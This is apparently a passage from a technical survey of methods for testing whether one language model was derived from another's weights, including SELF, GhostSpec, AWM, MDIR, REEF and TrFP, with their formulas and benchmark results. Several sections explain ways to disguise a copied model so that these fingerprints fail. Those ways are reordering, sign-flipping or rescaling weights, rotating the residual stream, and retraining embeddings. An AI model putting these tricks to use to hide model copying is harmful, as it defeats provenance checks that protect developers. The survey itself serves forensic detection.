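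For this reason, GhostSpec, the method from *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), uses the spectra of *QK*ᵀ and *VO* rather than those of the four separate attention matrices. An extended version of the paper (2025) tests both options on a chat version of Llama 2 with rescaled and permuted weights. The separate matrices gave a similarity of 0.26 with the original, far below the method's threshold of 0.85. The products gave 0.976, the highest score the formula allows.

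Spectra also change only slightly under ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a change Δ to a matrix moves each singular value by at most the largest singular value of Δ (Weyl's inequality).

### How SELF and GhostSpec compare spectra

SELF, the method of Zhang, Xu and Zheng, uses only the queries and keys of the first eight layers. From each layer it takes the 256 largest singular values of *QK*ᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of *QᵀK*. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector without turning it. Disguising the model turns *QᵀK* into *C*₁ᵀ(*QᵀK*)(*C*₁ᵀ)⁻¹, which is the same transformation in different coordinates, so its eigenvalues stay the same.

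Because *QᵀK* and *QK*ᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, both halves of the fingerprint describe *QK*ᵀ and are less independent than they look. The singular values record only how strongly *QK*ᵀ stretches vectors, while the eigenvalues also depend on how its output directions line up with its input directions.

SELF scales each list of 256 numbers to length 1 and adds up the absolute differences between the two models' lists. A total below 24 counts as a match. In the main test, which used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B as sources, totals were below 21 for derived models and above 34 for unrelated ones. Reordering the residual stream of another model, OPT-1.3B, changed its fingerprint by only 0.005. Random invertible changes to the queries and keys of its first eight layers altered it by 0.026.

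The separation depends heavily on the choice of layers and matrices. Zhang, Xu and Zheng measured the gap between the closest unrelated pair and the farthest derived pair. It was 11.3 with the first eight layers but −10.3 with the last eight, and −8.1 when they used values and outputs instead of queries and keys. A negative gap means some unrelated pairs looked more alike than some derived pairs. They chose the layers, matrices and threshold after seeing results like these, so part of the clean separation probably comes from tuning. On the benchmark of Shao and colleagues, SELF still identified 97.9% of derived models at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 88.8% for HuRef. The main model it missed was a merge that contained very little of the source.

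GhostSpec uses every layer and has to cope with models of different depths:

1. In each layer, compute the singular values of *QK*ᵀ and *VO*.
2. To compare a layer of one model with a layer of the other, keep only the largest values. The number to keep comes from the effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry most of the stretching, and the method uses the lower of the two layers' ranks.
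3. Rescale each list to run from 0 to 1, take the mean squared difference, and average it over the two products.
4. Match the layers in order so that the total distance is as small as possible, with a penalty of 0.002 for each skipped layer.
5. Convert the average distance *d* between matched layers into a similarity score, 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−1000(*d* − 0.00371))).

Identical spectra have *d* = 0, which gives the maximum of 0.976. The threshold of 0.85 corresponds to a distance of about 0.002. A simpler variant, GhostSpec-corr, replaces each list with its average and correlates the resulting curves across layers.

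Wang, Ma and colleagues picked both thresholds to fit the same 55 pairs of models they then reported results on. The thresholds also gave the right answer for 12 new pairs in *Ghost in the Transformer*, but two unrelated models, Qwen2.5-3B and MiniMA-3B, scored 0.6097 on the simpler variant, just under its threshold of 0.61. The full method gave that pair a score of zero.

### A fingerprint of eight numbers

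He, Chen and colleagues compress the spectrum much further in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (October 2026). Their fingerprint uses only one matrix per layer, the "gate" matrix of the feed-forward block. In most recent models, this block expands the token's list of numbers with two matrices, "gate" and "up". It applies a nonlinear function to the gate's result, multiplies that by the up result entry by entry, and shrinks the product with a "down" matrix.

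For each layer, He and colleagues take the gate's largest singular values, divide them by their sum to get shares *p*ᵢ, and compute the effective rank, exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ). With 64 equal singular values it would be 64, and it falls as a few come to dominate. They split the layers into eight consecutive groups and average within each group, which gives eight numbers per model. They compare two models by centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score for matrices that ignores rotation and scale. Because each model has only one column of numbers, CKA here equals the squared correlation.

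In the first test, on 29 pairs, derived models scored at least 0.91 and unrelated ones at most 0.23. On a larger set of 120 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 caught 90% of derived pairs but also flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones (4.4%). The results also depended heavily on the number of singular values kept. At a 1% false positive rate, the method caught 83% of derived pairs with 64 values and 43% with 128.

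If the eight numbers were independent random draws, about three in 10,000 unrelated pairs would have a squared correlation above 0.9. The actual rate was more than a hundred times higher, presumably because effective rank tends to vary similarly with depth in different models.

### Similar spectra in unrelated models

This is a problem for spectral methods generally. Two large random matrices of the same shape and scale have almost the same spectrum, even when their entries are unrelated. The spectrum shows how much a matrix stretches its inputs but not in which directions, and most of the trace of the random initialization is in those directions. Spectra can therefore distinguish unrelated models only if training has shaped the spectra differently.

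Thakur and Khoury (2026) ran the most direct test of this in *Training Leaves Traces*. They trained eight GPT-2 models of about 30 million parameters on the same children's stories with the same recipe but different random initial weights. They then modified some of them by fine-tuning, pruning and quantization. The distance between singular values distinguished derived models from unrelated ones with an AUC of only 0.73, while the cosine similarity between weights reached an AUC of 1. The models were tiny and the singular-value measure was cruder than SELF or GhostSpec, but the result is what one would expect if the recipe strongly influences the spectrum.

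Full-size models show the same effect. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B with six unrelated models. GhostSpec gave four of them high scores: 0.94 for the original LLaMA-7B, 0.91 and 0.80 for two versions of OpenLLaMA, and 0.89 for Qwen1.5-7B. An examiner using the published threshold of either variant would have reported at least three of the six as derived. The cosine between the weights was 0.06 or less for all four. In their own tests, Wang, Ma and colleagues found a score of 0.78 for Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B. That score is under the threshold, but the distance used to compute it is only about a quarter larger than the cutoff.

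Zhang, Prasad and colleagues propose a different spectral fingerprint, which has the same difficulty. They reduce each matrix to one number, which measures how steeply the upper half of its squared singular values falls off, and compare how this number varies from layer to layer. LLaMA-7B scored 0.92 against Llama-2-7B. A copy of Llama-2-7B with half its weights pruned scored 0.89, and a merged model scored between 0.80 and 0.87 against its three parents. Any threshold low enough to accept the pruned and merged models would also accept LLaMA-7B. The fingerprint is more useful for picking the most likely source from a list, because the true source only has to score higher than the other candidates.

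SELF's unrelated models were an easier test in this respect because they included GPT2-Large, OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B, whose designs differ considerably from Llama 2's. So a low SELF distance between two models that one developer trained with nearly the same recipe would be weaker evidence than the reported gap between 21 and 34 suggests.

HuRef's terms have less of this weakness because they keep the directions. Two independent matrices with 16.8 million entries each are nearly at right angles unless something systematic lines them up, so the baseline score for unrelated models is close to zero. Spectra are all lists of positive, decreasing numbers, so even those of unrelated models resemble each other, and the examiner has to learn from many examples how much resemblance is normal.

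### Centered residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury also keep the directions but drop the tokens. Their fingerprint starts from the product *W*₁*W*₂, or the up and down matrices in a gated block. The product takes the residual stream's *d* positions back to the same *d* positions, so each diagonal entry links a position to itself. Training gives nearly every transformer an unusually strong diagonal, most often a negative one. That makes unrelated models look slightly alike, so Thakur and Khoury remove the diagonal's average:

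*R* = *W*₁*W*₂ − (tr(*W*₁*W*₂)/*d*) *I*

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. They flatten each layer's *R* into a vector, match the layers to get the highest cosines, and average those cosines. In the GPT-2 test, the removal cut the average similarity between independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

Llama-2-7B's chat version scored 0.995 against the original model, and Vicuna, another chatbot, scored 0.996. Seven independently trained models with the same dimensions scored no more than 0.0004. Small distilled GPT-2 students that started from random weights scored about 0.002, as unrelated models should.

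Thakur and Khoury then shuffled the feed-forward units in tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Their score changed by less than one part in ten million, while the cosine similarity between the weights lost more than 93% of its signal in every case. In small networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, rescaling the units did not disrupt the score either, but it reduced the AUC of the plain singular-value distance to zero.

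But these tests shuffled only the units inside the blocks. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating the residual stream would destroy the signature, but argue that the normalization gains prevent such rotations in ordinary models. The gains do not prevent reordering, which is a special case of rotation. Reordering the stream turns *W*₁*W*₂ into *P*⁻¹*W*₁*W*₂*P*, which moves almost every entry. A copy disguised this way would score close to zero even though it gave identical answers. HuRef avoids this problem with its embeddings, and the spectral methods do so by discarding directions.

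### Which changes each fingerprint survives

The table follows from the formulas. "Unchanged" includes cases where the fingerprint does not use the affected matrices at all.

| Fingerprint | Reordering feed-forward units | Rescaling feed-forward units | Reordering the residual stream or flipping its signs | Invertible changes inside attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef's terms | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
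| SELF | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| GhostSpec | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Steepness of each matrix's spectrum | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged | Changes, except under rotation or uniform rescaling |
| Eight numbers from the gate | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Centered residual signature | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |

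Rescaling that preserves the block's output doesn't change the gate's spectrum. In a typical gated block, someone can multiply the up matrix by a factor and divide the down matrix by the same factor without affecting the output. They can't offset a rescaling of the gate in the same way, because the gate's values pass through a nonlinear function.

None of the six formulas includes the normalization gains, a weakness the table doesn't show. Someone can double one gain and halve the matching row of every matrix that reads from it. The model's answers stay the same, but *Q*, *K*, *V*, *W*₁ and the gate all change, and so does every fingerprint in the table. QuaRot's rotation has the same effect. An examiner can prevent this by multiplying the gains into the next matrices in both models before computing the fingerprints. After that, even a full rotation of the stream leaves every fingerprint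 in the table unchanged except the centered residual signature.

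## Undoing the reordering before comparing weights

Reordering doesn't affect invariants because they leave out everything it can change. An examiner can instead work out how the suspect model was reordered, reorder the source model the same way, and compare the weights directly. This keeps more of the information that distinguishes a model descended from the source from one that was only trained with the same recipe, and it can also reveal how the suspect was made. But the examiner needs some part of the model where the original order is still recognizable.

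The examiner can usually work out the reordering from the embedding matrix. Each row belongs to a token, and the model's vocabulary file gives every token's text, so the examiner can match the rows of two models by their text. Shuffling the residual stream reorders the matrix's columns but must leave each row attached to its token. Each column is therefore a list of tens of thousands of numbers labeled by token, and the examiner only has to find its matching column in the other model.

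### Matching the columns

AWM, which Zeng and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, has six steps:

1. Find the tokens that appear in both vocabularies, and keep only their rows of the two embedding matrices.
2. Compute the cosine between every column of the source's matrix and every column of the suspect's.
3. Pair the columns one to one so that the absolute cosines add up to as much as possible.
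4. Look at the sign of each pair's cosine. A negative one means that someone flipped that column's sign.
5. Apply the same reordering and sign flips to the rows of the source's Q and K matrices in every layer.
6. Score each of these matrices against the suspect's with a corrected form of centered kernel alignment (CKA), and average the absolute scores over all layers.

The third step is an example of the assignment problem, which is to pair the members of two groups so that the total score is as high as possible. Suppose the source has columns 1, 2 and 3, the suspect has columns a, b and c, and their cosines are:

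| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Taking the highest cosine first pairs 1 with b, then 3 with a, which leaves 2 with c, for a total of 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 1.50. Pairing 1 with c, 2 with b and 3 with a gives 0.70 + 0.75 + 0.60 = 2.05, the highest total of the six possible pairings. The cosine between 1 and c is negative, so the suspect's columns a, b and c are the source's columns 3, 2 and minus 1. The examiner puts the rows of the source's Q and K matrices in that order and flips the signs in the last row of each.

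In a lightly modified model, the right pairs have cosines near 1 or −1 and the rest are near 0, so taking the highest cosine first would also work. The full search matters when heavy training has made the right pairs harder to distinguish. A real model may have 4,096 columns, too many to try every pairing, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of columns. If someone pruned columns from the suspect, some of the source's columns get no partner.

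Choosing the best of so many pairings will make even two unrelated embedding matrices look somewhat alike. This doesn't inflate AWM's score, because AWM chooses the pairing using only the embeddings and then computes the score from Q and K, where an accidental match between embeddings gives no advantage.

### How centered kernel alignment works

After the fifth step, the rows of the two Q matrices correspond, but their columns may not, because someone could have rotated the queries and keys within each attention head in the ways that RoPE allows. AWM uses a similarity score that these rotations don't change, so it doesn't need to recover them.

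Let *X* and *Y* be two matrices with *n* matching rows, though not necessarily the same number of columns. CKA starts from *S* = *XX*ᵀ and *T* = *YY*ᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between pairs of rows. It then compares the two sets of dot products:

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = tr(*SHTH*) / √(tr(*SHSH*) · tr(*THTH*))

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix *H* subtracts averages and is defined as *H* = *I* − (1/*n*)**11**ᵀ, where **1** is a column of ones. The score is high when rows that are similar to each other in *X* are also similar in *Y*.

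Rotating *X* by *R* and multiplying it by a number *c* changes *S* to

(*cXR*)(*cXR*)ᵀ = *c*² *XRR*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *c*²*S*

because *RR*ᵀ is the identity. The top of the fraction grows by *c*², and so does the bottom, where *c*⁴ appears under the square root. The score stays the same. Reordering the rows of only one matrix would change it, however, which is why AWM has to align them first.

Zeng and colleagues disguised five models, including Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, by reordering, sign-flipping, rescaling and rotating their weights. AWM gave every disguised copy a score of 100%.

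But their analysis omits one change that ordinary RoPE models permit. Someone can multiply a rotating pair of query entries by 100 and divide the matching key entries by 100, then do the reverse with another pair. The attention scores don't change, but the enlarged columns dominate *S* for both Q and K, so CKA would fall close to zero. The examiner can prevent this by first rescaling every pair in both models so that its query and key columns are equally large.

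### The small-sample bias

Ordinary CKA can give unrelated matrices a near-perfect score when they have few rows (samples) and many columns (dimensions). Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated random matrices with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, and the CKA between them was 0.976.

The diagonals of *S* and *T* cause the problem. A diagonal entry is a row's dot product with itself, which is about *d*, the number of columns, when the row's entries are standard normal. Dot products between different rows are only about √*d* in size, with random signs. When *d* is much larger than *n*, both matrices are close to *d* times the identity, so they resemble each other only because of their diagonals. For random matrices of the same shape, CKA is about *d*/(*d* + *n*), which for these sizes is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976.

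The correction sets the diagonals of *S* and *T* to zero, giving *S*₀ and *T*₀, and replaces tr(*SHTH*) with

tr(*S*₀*T*₀) + (**1**ᵀ*S*₀**1**)(**1**ᵀ*T*₀**1**) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − (2/(*n* − 2)) **1**ᵀ*S*₀*T*₀**1**

The first term compares the dot products between different rows, and the other two have the effect of subtracting averages. The same replacement applies to both terms under the square root. The result, unbiased CKA, is still unaffected by rotation and scale but can be negative, so AWM takes absolute values. Tang and colleagues' two random matrices had a corrected score of 0.001.

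AWM compares matrices with thousands of rows, but the bias would still be large. By the same approximation, two unrelated 4,096 by 4,096 query matrices would score about 0.5, and two key matrices with 1,024 columns about 0.2. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on fine-tuned models, the average z-score, which measures how far a derived pair stands out from unrelated ones, was 356 with the correction and 18 without it.

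### Pairing layers

If the suspect has fewer layers than the source, the examiner doesn't know which layers to compare. AWM scores every layer of one model against every layer of the other, then solves the assignment problem again to match the layers. For a 32-layer source and a 16-layer suspect, it makes 512 comparisons and picks the 16 pairs with the highest total score.

The chosen layer pairs don't have to follow the models' order, so the examiner can use their order as an extra check. If someone made the suspect by deleting layers, the best pairs should appear in the same order in both models, whereas pairs from unrelated models will probably be in no consistent order.

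### AWM on unrelated models

Zeng and colleagues tested how often AWM produces false matches, using ten independently trained models with about 7 billion parameters and ten with about 13 billion. They compared every pair of the same size, for a total of 90 unrelated pairs.

| | Mean, 7B | Highest, 7B | Mean, 13B | Highest, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 0.49% | 1.5% | 0.26% | 0.8% |
| HuRef | 3.56% | 12.0% | 2.17% | 7.5% |

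Two versions of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, had the highest AWM score. All 60 derived models in the same paper scored higher than every unrelated pair. One comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a single Nvidia 3090, a consumer graphics card.

Pairs from the same developer are a harder test, because they share much of their design and training recipe. *Who Built This Model?* compared models of different sizes from one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found that AWM scored them as low as models from different developers. The paper treats this as a weakness because it aims to recognize a series. It is an advantage for an examiner who wants to know whether one model was made from another, especially as AWM scored pairs of base models and their fine-tuned versions at 0.998 or higher in the same paper. The standard-deviation curves and many spectral fingerprints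 do worse on same-developer pairs.

### Recovering a rotation with MDIR

Zhang and Goldstein start from the same embeddings but look for a rotation rather than a reordering. Their method is called MDIR, short for Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction. If *E* and *E*′ are the source's and suspect's embeddings for their shared tokens, MDIR computes *M* = *E*′ᵀ*E* and splits it into a rotation and a pure stretch. This is the polar decomposition. It follows from the singular value decomposition: if *M* = *U*Σ*Z*ᵀ, the rotation is

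*R* = *UZ*ᵀ

which amounts to setting every stretching factor to 1. Of all rotations, *R* brings the source's embeddings closest to the suspect's.

The pattern of *R* indicates whether the suspect model was reordered or is unrelated. If nobody reordered it, *R* is close to the identity, with entries near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. If someone did, the large entries move off the diagonal, but each row and column still has exactly one. For unrelated models, *R* looks like random noise.

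MDIR then uses the Hungarian algorithm to pick one entry from each row and column so that their sum, *t*, is as large as possible. For a perfect copy of a model with embeddings of width *n*, *t* equals *n*. The published search looks only for positive entries, so someone could defeat this step by flipping the sign of every position in the stream. Taking absolute values, as AWM does, would prevent this.

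Noise affects *t* much less than it affects a direct comparison. Zhang and Goldstein added noise three times as large as the weights to the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B, well past the point where both models stopped working. The cosine with the original embeddings fell to 0.316, but *t* stayed at 98% and 93% of its maximum, probably because *M* sums contributions from more than a hundred thousand tokens, so most of the noise cancels out.

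MDIR can also show which layers of one model came from which layers of another. Zhang and Goldstein first align the streams with the rotation from the embeddings, then use the value matrices to test every pair of layers. For SOLAR-10.7B, a 48-layer model, this showed that the developers had stacked the last 24 layers of the 32-layer Mistral-7B on top of its first 24, as their technical report says. AWM's one-to-one pairing could not show this, because 16 of Mistral's layers appear twice. For Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta pruned from Llama-3.1-8B, MDIR showed that the developers had kept the first six layers, the last three, and every third layer in between.

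### What MDIR's p-value assumes

Unlike AWM, MDIR produces a p-value, the probability of a match at least this strong if the models were unrelated. For a rotation drawn uniformly at random, the sum of the diagonal entries is close to a standard normal variable, whatever the size of the matrix. The chance that it exceeds *t* therefore falls off roughly as e^(−*t*²/2). Because MDIR picks the best of *n*! possible orders, Zhang and Goldstein multiply by that number:

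*p* ≈ *n*! · e^(−*t*²/2)

For a model of width 896, *p* is below 1 only when *t* exceeds about 102. When *t* is 179.6, *p* is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

The formula is an approximation. Zhang and Goldstein prove that the exponent is right in the limit of very wide models, but they ignore smaller corrections. These make no practical difference for a value as small as 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰, though they could matter in a borderline case.

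The more important assumption is that *R* is uniformly random for unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein prove this when one of the embedding matrices consists of independent normal random numbers, which describes a model only before training. Training could undo the randomness, because AdamW and the normalization gains treat each position of the residual stream separately and could push the same kind of information onto single positions in unrelated models.

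Even a slight departure from uniformity could matter, because *p* is very sensitive to *t*. At a width of 896, raising *t* from 102 to 103 lowers *p* from about 0.07 to 10⁻⁴⁶. A single perfectly aligned column adds 1 to *t*. If about twenty columns of two unrelated models aligned for a reason other than descent, the formula could return an extremely small p-value.

The available evidence suggests this rarely happens. On the benchmark of Shao and colleagues, no unrelated pair had a p-value below 0.001, while every derived pair was below 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested the assumption more directly on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random seeds. McCann fitted rotations between the copies' activations. The rotations' eigenvalues were statistically indistinguishable from those of uniformly random rotations, and their distance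 from the identity matched the theoretical value to within 0.1%. However, the test used activations rather than embeddings, and the models had only 70 million parameters. McCann says the main remaining test is on models with more than 10 billion.

The p-value also concerns only whether the two models started from independent random weights, not which one came first or whether anyone copied improperly.

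### When the embeddings are changed or missing

Both methods depend on shared tokens, but AWM needs far fewer. Zeng and colleagues found that AWM still separated derived models from unrelated ones when the vocabularies shared only about 100 tokens. MDIR needs at least as many shared tokens as the embeddings have columns, often several thousand, because otherwise many different rotations fit equally well. Vocabularies built by different developers usually share many tokens, since they all contain single characters and common words.

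Someone could try to remove the evidence by giving the model a new tokenizer and training new embeddings. Zhang and Goldstein did this to Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its embeddings with zeros, switched to a tokenizer with a vocabulary about a third as large, and trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens.

| Training tokens | *t* (maximum 896) | p-value | Columns matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
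| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | Not significant | 110 |
| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ | 828 |
| 4.82 billion | 254.6 | 10⁻¹¹⁸¹³ | 896 |
| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ | 896 |

The new embeddings drifted back toward the old arrangement, presumably because the inherited layers were still set up to use each kind of information in its original position. An examiner who tested the model early on would have found no match in the embeddings but would still have found one in the other matrices.

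A full rotation of the residual stream, like the one in QuaRot, makes every column of the suspect's embeddings a mixture of all the source's columns, so AWM has no matching columns to pair. The polar decomposition still recovers the rotation. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) uses this decomposition to restore a disguised model before looking for a watermark. The method multiplies the normalization gains into the next matrices in both models, fits the rotation to the embeddings, and applies the inverse rotation to the rest of the suspect's weights. It then pairs the attention heads by solving another assignment problem, based on invariant products such as *QK*ᵀ.

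However, finding a best rotation doesn't show that two models are related, because one exists for any pair. MDIR's p-value doesn't help either, since it detects only rotations that are close to a reordering. The examiner has to apply the rotation to matrices that weren't used to find it, such as each layer's value matrices, and check whether they now match. Zhang and Goldstein warn that even this check can fail if someone has also multiplied the value matrices by an arbitrary invertible matrix, which their method can't always recover.

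If the input embeddings are unusable, the examiner can try the output matrix that turns the final hidden state into token scores, since it also has one labeled list of numbers per token. If neither is usable, the examiner has to recover the order from the layers themselves. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), a paper on hiding users' text from the company that runs a model, describes how an attacker could do this. The attacker looks for two rotations, one for the residual stream and one for the queries and keys, that together turn the known Q and K matrices into the disguised ones. The attacker holds one rotation fixed, solves exactly for the other, and alternates between them. This search can settle on a poor answer because each step depends on the previous guess.

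Simple shuffles of internal units are easier to undo without embeddings. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) shuffled the units of a small five-layer network and two standard image-recognition models, VGG11 and ResNet18. Matching units by their weights recovered every one correctly. The shuffled copies had no further training, though, so each unit still had an exact counterpart.

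## Running the model and comparing its activations

Pruning, added layers or a wider design can leave the source and suspect with weight matrices of different shapes, which makes the matrices awkward to compare. An examiner with weight access can avoid this problem by running both models on the same inputs and comparing their activations. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 represents each token with 4,096 numbers, while a pruned version may use only 2,048. But 200 inputs produce 200 rows of activations in either model, so the examiner can match rows by input and check whether inputs with similar activations in the source also have similar activations in the suspect.

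This also removes most of the reordering problem. Rearranging the inside of a block never changes the residual stream, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignores any reordering, rotation or rescaling of the stream itself. When Tang and colleagues applied every kind of reordering at once to Llama-3.1-8B, the CKA between the original's activations and the copy's was still 0.9998.

The drawback is that activations depend on what a model has learned, and two developers can teach unrelated models much the same things.

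### How REEF works

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REEF*, first trained small classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using Llama-2-7B's activations after layer 18. The same classifiers were still right about 80% of the time on models fine-tuned from Llama 2, but only about half the time, which is chance, on unrelated models such as Mistral-7B. Positions in the residual stream evidently keep their meaning through fine-tuning. But a classifier needs a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order, so it stops working if the stream is pruned or reordered.

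REEF therefore replaces the classifier with CKA:

1. Take 200 inputs from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.
2. Run each input through both models and record the last token's hidden state after layer 18. Two models may split a text into different numbers of tokens, but both have a last one, and it can draw on everything before it.
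3. Stack the 200 hidden states into one matrix per model.
4. Compute the CKA between the two matrices.
5. Compare the score with a threshold. In the original tests, derived models scored above 0.8 and unrelated ones below 0.5, and later papers usually treat 0.5 as the dividing line.

With Llama-2-7B as the source, REEF's average score at layer 18 was 0.997 for derived models and 0.222 for unrelated ones. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other gave nearly the same separation, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues used a single layer. Even Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 700 billion additional tokens, scored above 0.99.

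### Why unrelated models score high

Several other teams have found much higher scores for unrelated models. In the AWM tests, Zeng and colleagues measured average REEF scores of 42% and 47% on unrelated pairs, with some pairs above 95%.

The small-sample bias of ordinary CKA may contribute to the problem, since REEF compares matrices with only 200 rows and thousands of columns. To see how much correcting this bias helps, Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models, none of them made from another: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Falcon3-7B and three Qwen models. On 200 TruthfulQA inputs, every pair still had a corrected score between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.774.

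Tang and colleagues then kept the seven architectures but replaced all the weights with random numbers. Similarity fell to between 0.31 and 0.54 for most pairs, with an average of 0.46, so a good part of it doesn't come from training. It probably comes from the inputs, because two questions that share words or end in the same token start out with similar activations in any transformer. Training adds about 0.23 on average. Tang and colleagues connect this increase to earlier findings that models trained on similar data and tasks converge on similar activations, as one would expect if the models all learn which questions are about the same subject.

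Convergence matters more here than the bias. The bias is severe for purely random activations, but real ones vary mostly along a few directions, which presumably keeps it small. In a second test, Tang and colleagues added the instruction-tuned version of each of the seven models and ran REEF on all 14:

| | Average, ordinary CKA | Average, corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its own instruction-tuned version | 0.843 | 0.801 |
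| Unrelated models | 0.718 | 0.646 |

The correction lowers both averages by a similar amount, and the two groups still overlap. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 against its instruction-tuned version and 0.685 against the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, so no threshold can classify both pairs correctly.

Image models show the same tendency. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) compared seven versions of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, trained with different recipes and random seeds. Their median similarity was 0.776 on a version of CKA calibrated against chance, compared with 0.547 for unrelated image models. None of the seven descended from another, so a shared architecture alone raised the score.

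REEF's scores also depend on the probe inputs. In the SELF paper, its scores for Llama-2-7B against seven unrelated models varied widely across five datasets and reached 0.678 on SST2, a collection of short movie-review excerpts. The REEF paper reports a gap in scores between derived and unrelated models of about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Zhang, Liu and colleagues recommend TruthfulQA because it gives the widest gap, but they tested only one source model and ten suspect models. Tang and colleagues found high scores between unrelated newer models with TruthfulQA as well.

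Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, found that CKA can falsely match unrelated models and miss related ones. ChatGLM2-6B and Llama-3-8B, which come from different developers, had a CKA of 0.907, while SOLAR-10.7B and its source, Mistral-7B, had a CKA of only 0.323.

Wu, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification*, also found that REEF hardly distinguished a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.2-3B from the smaller Llama-3.2-1B or from Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute this to safetensors, the file format the models were stored in. That is hard to believe, because the format doesn't affect a model's activations once the model has loaded. Convergence is a better explanation.

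### Following the path through the layers

Tang and colleagues propose trajectory fingerprinting (TrFP), which measures how a model's activations move from layer to layer and ignores where they are. They argue that two unrelated models may end up with similar activations but should reach them by different steps, because each layer's contribution depends on that layer's own weights.

For one input, let *h*₀ be the last token's embedding and *h*ₗ its hidden state after layer *l*. TrFP computes three numbers at each layer:

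- ρₗ = |*h*ₗ − *h*ₗ₋₁| / |*h*ₗ₋₁|, how strongly the layer changes the hidden state relative to its length
- δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁, how that strength differs from the previous layer's (0 for the first layer)
- *e*ₗ = |*h*ₗ − *h*₀|, how far the hidden state has moved from its starting point

Take a model with two layers and hidden states of two numbers, which go from (3, 4) to (6, 8) to (3, 12):

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
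|---|---|---|
| Change in the hidden state | (3, 4), length 5 | (−3, 4), length 5 |
| ρ | 5/5 = 1 | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| δ | 0 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| *e* | 5 | 8 |

Both steps have length 5, but they point in different directions, so the distance from start to end is 8 rather than 10. Swapping the two positions in every hidden state, or rotating them all the same way, would not change these three numbers, because they depend only on lengths.

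The raw numbers would still make most models look alike, since each layer changes all inputs by roughly similar amounts. TrFP therefore subtracts each layer's average over all 200 inputs. If a layer's ρ is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for three inputs, the fingerprint keeps −0.1, 0 and +0.1, which show which inputs the layer changes more or less than usual. TrFP then divides ρ, δ and *e* by their typical spread across the whole model so that none dominates. The division also cancels any rescaling of the stream.

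To compare two models, the examiner pairs their layers by relative depth, matching first with first, last with last and the rest evenly in between. For each input and each pair of layers, they compute the cosine between the source's three numbers and the suspect's. The score is the average of these cosines and can range from −1 to 1. For Llama-2-7B, the fingerprint has three numbers for each of 200 inputs at each of 32 layers, or 19,200 in total, compared with 819,200 for REEF's single layer.

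### What TrFP's test shows

Tang and colleagues tested the method on the same seven families, with eight models in each. Besides the base and instruction-tuned versions, the families included fine-tuned, adapter-based, merged, quantized and distilled models. The 14 base and instruction-tuned versions served as sources, giving 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The table uses a threshold of 0.5 for every method and includes two other activation methods. CREF, an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, compares activations along directions that represent particular concepts. AttnDiff (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *ATTNDIFF*, 2026) compares how models' attention shifts when one word of a prompt changes.

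| Method | Average, related | Average, unrelated | Related pairs missed | Unrelated pairs reported as derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of all weights (PCS) | 0.906 | 0.034 | 7 | 0 |
| HuRef's terms | 0.933 | 0.003 | 6 | 0 |
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 0 | 672 |
| CREF | 0.898 | 0.692 | 0 | 658 |
| AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.751 | 0 | 480 |
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 0 | 0 |

(PCS could not handle the quantized models, so its row covers 84 related and 588 unrelated pairs.)

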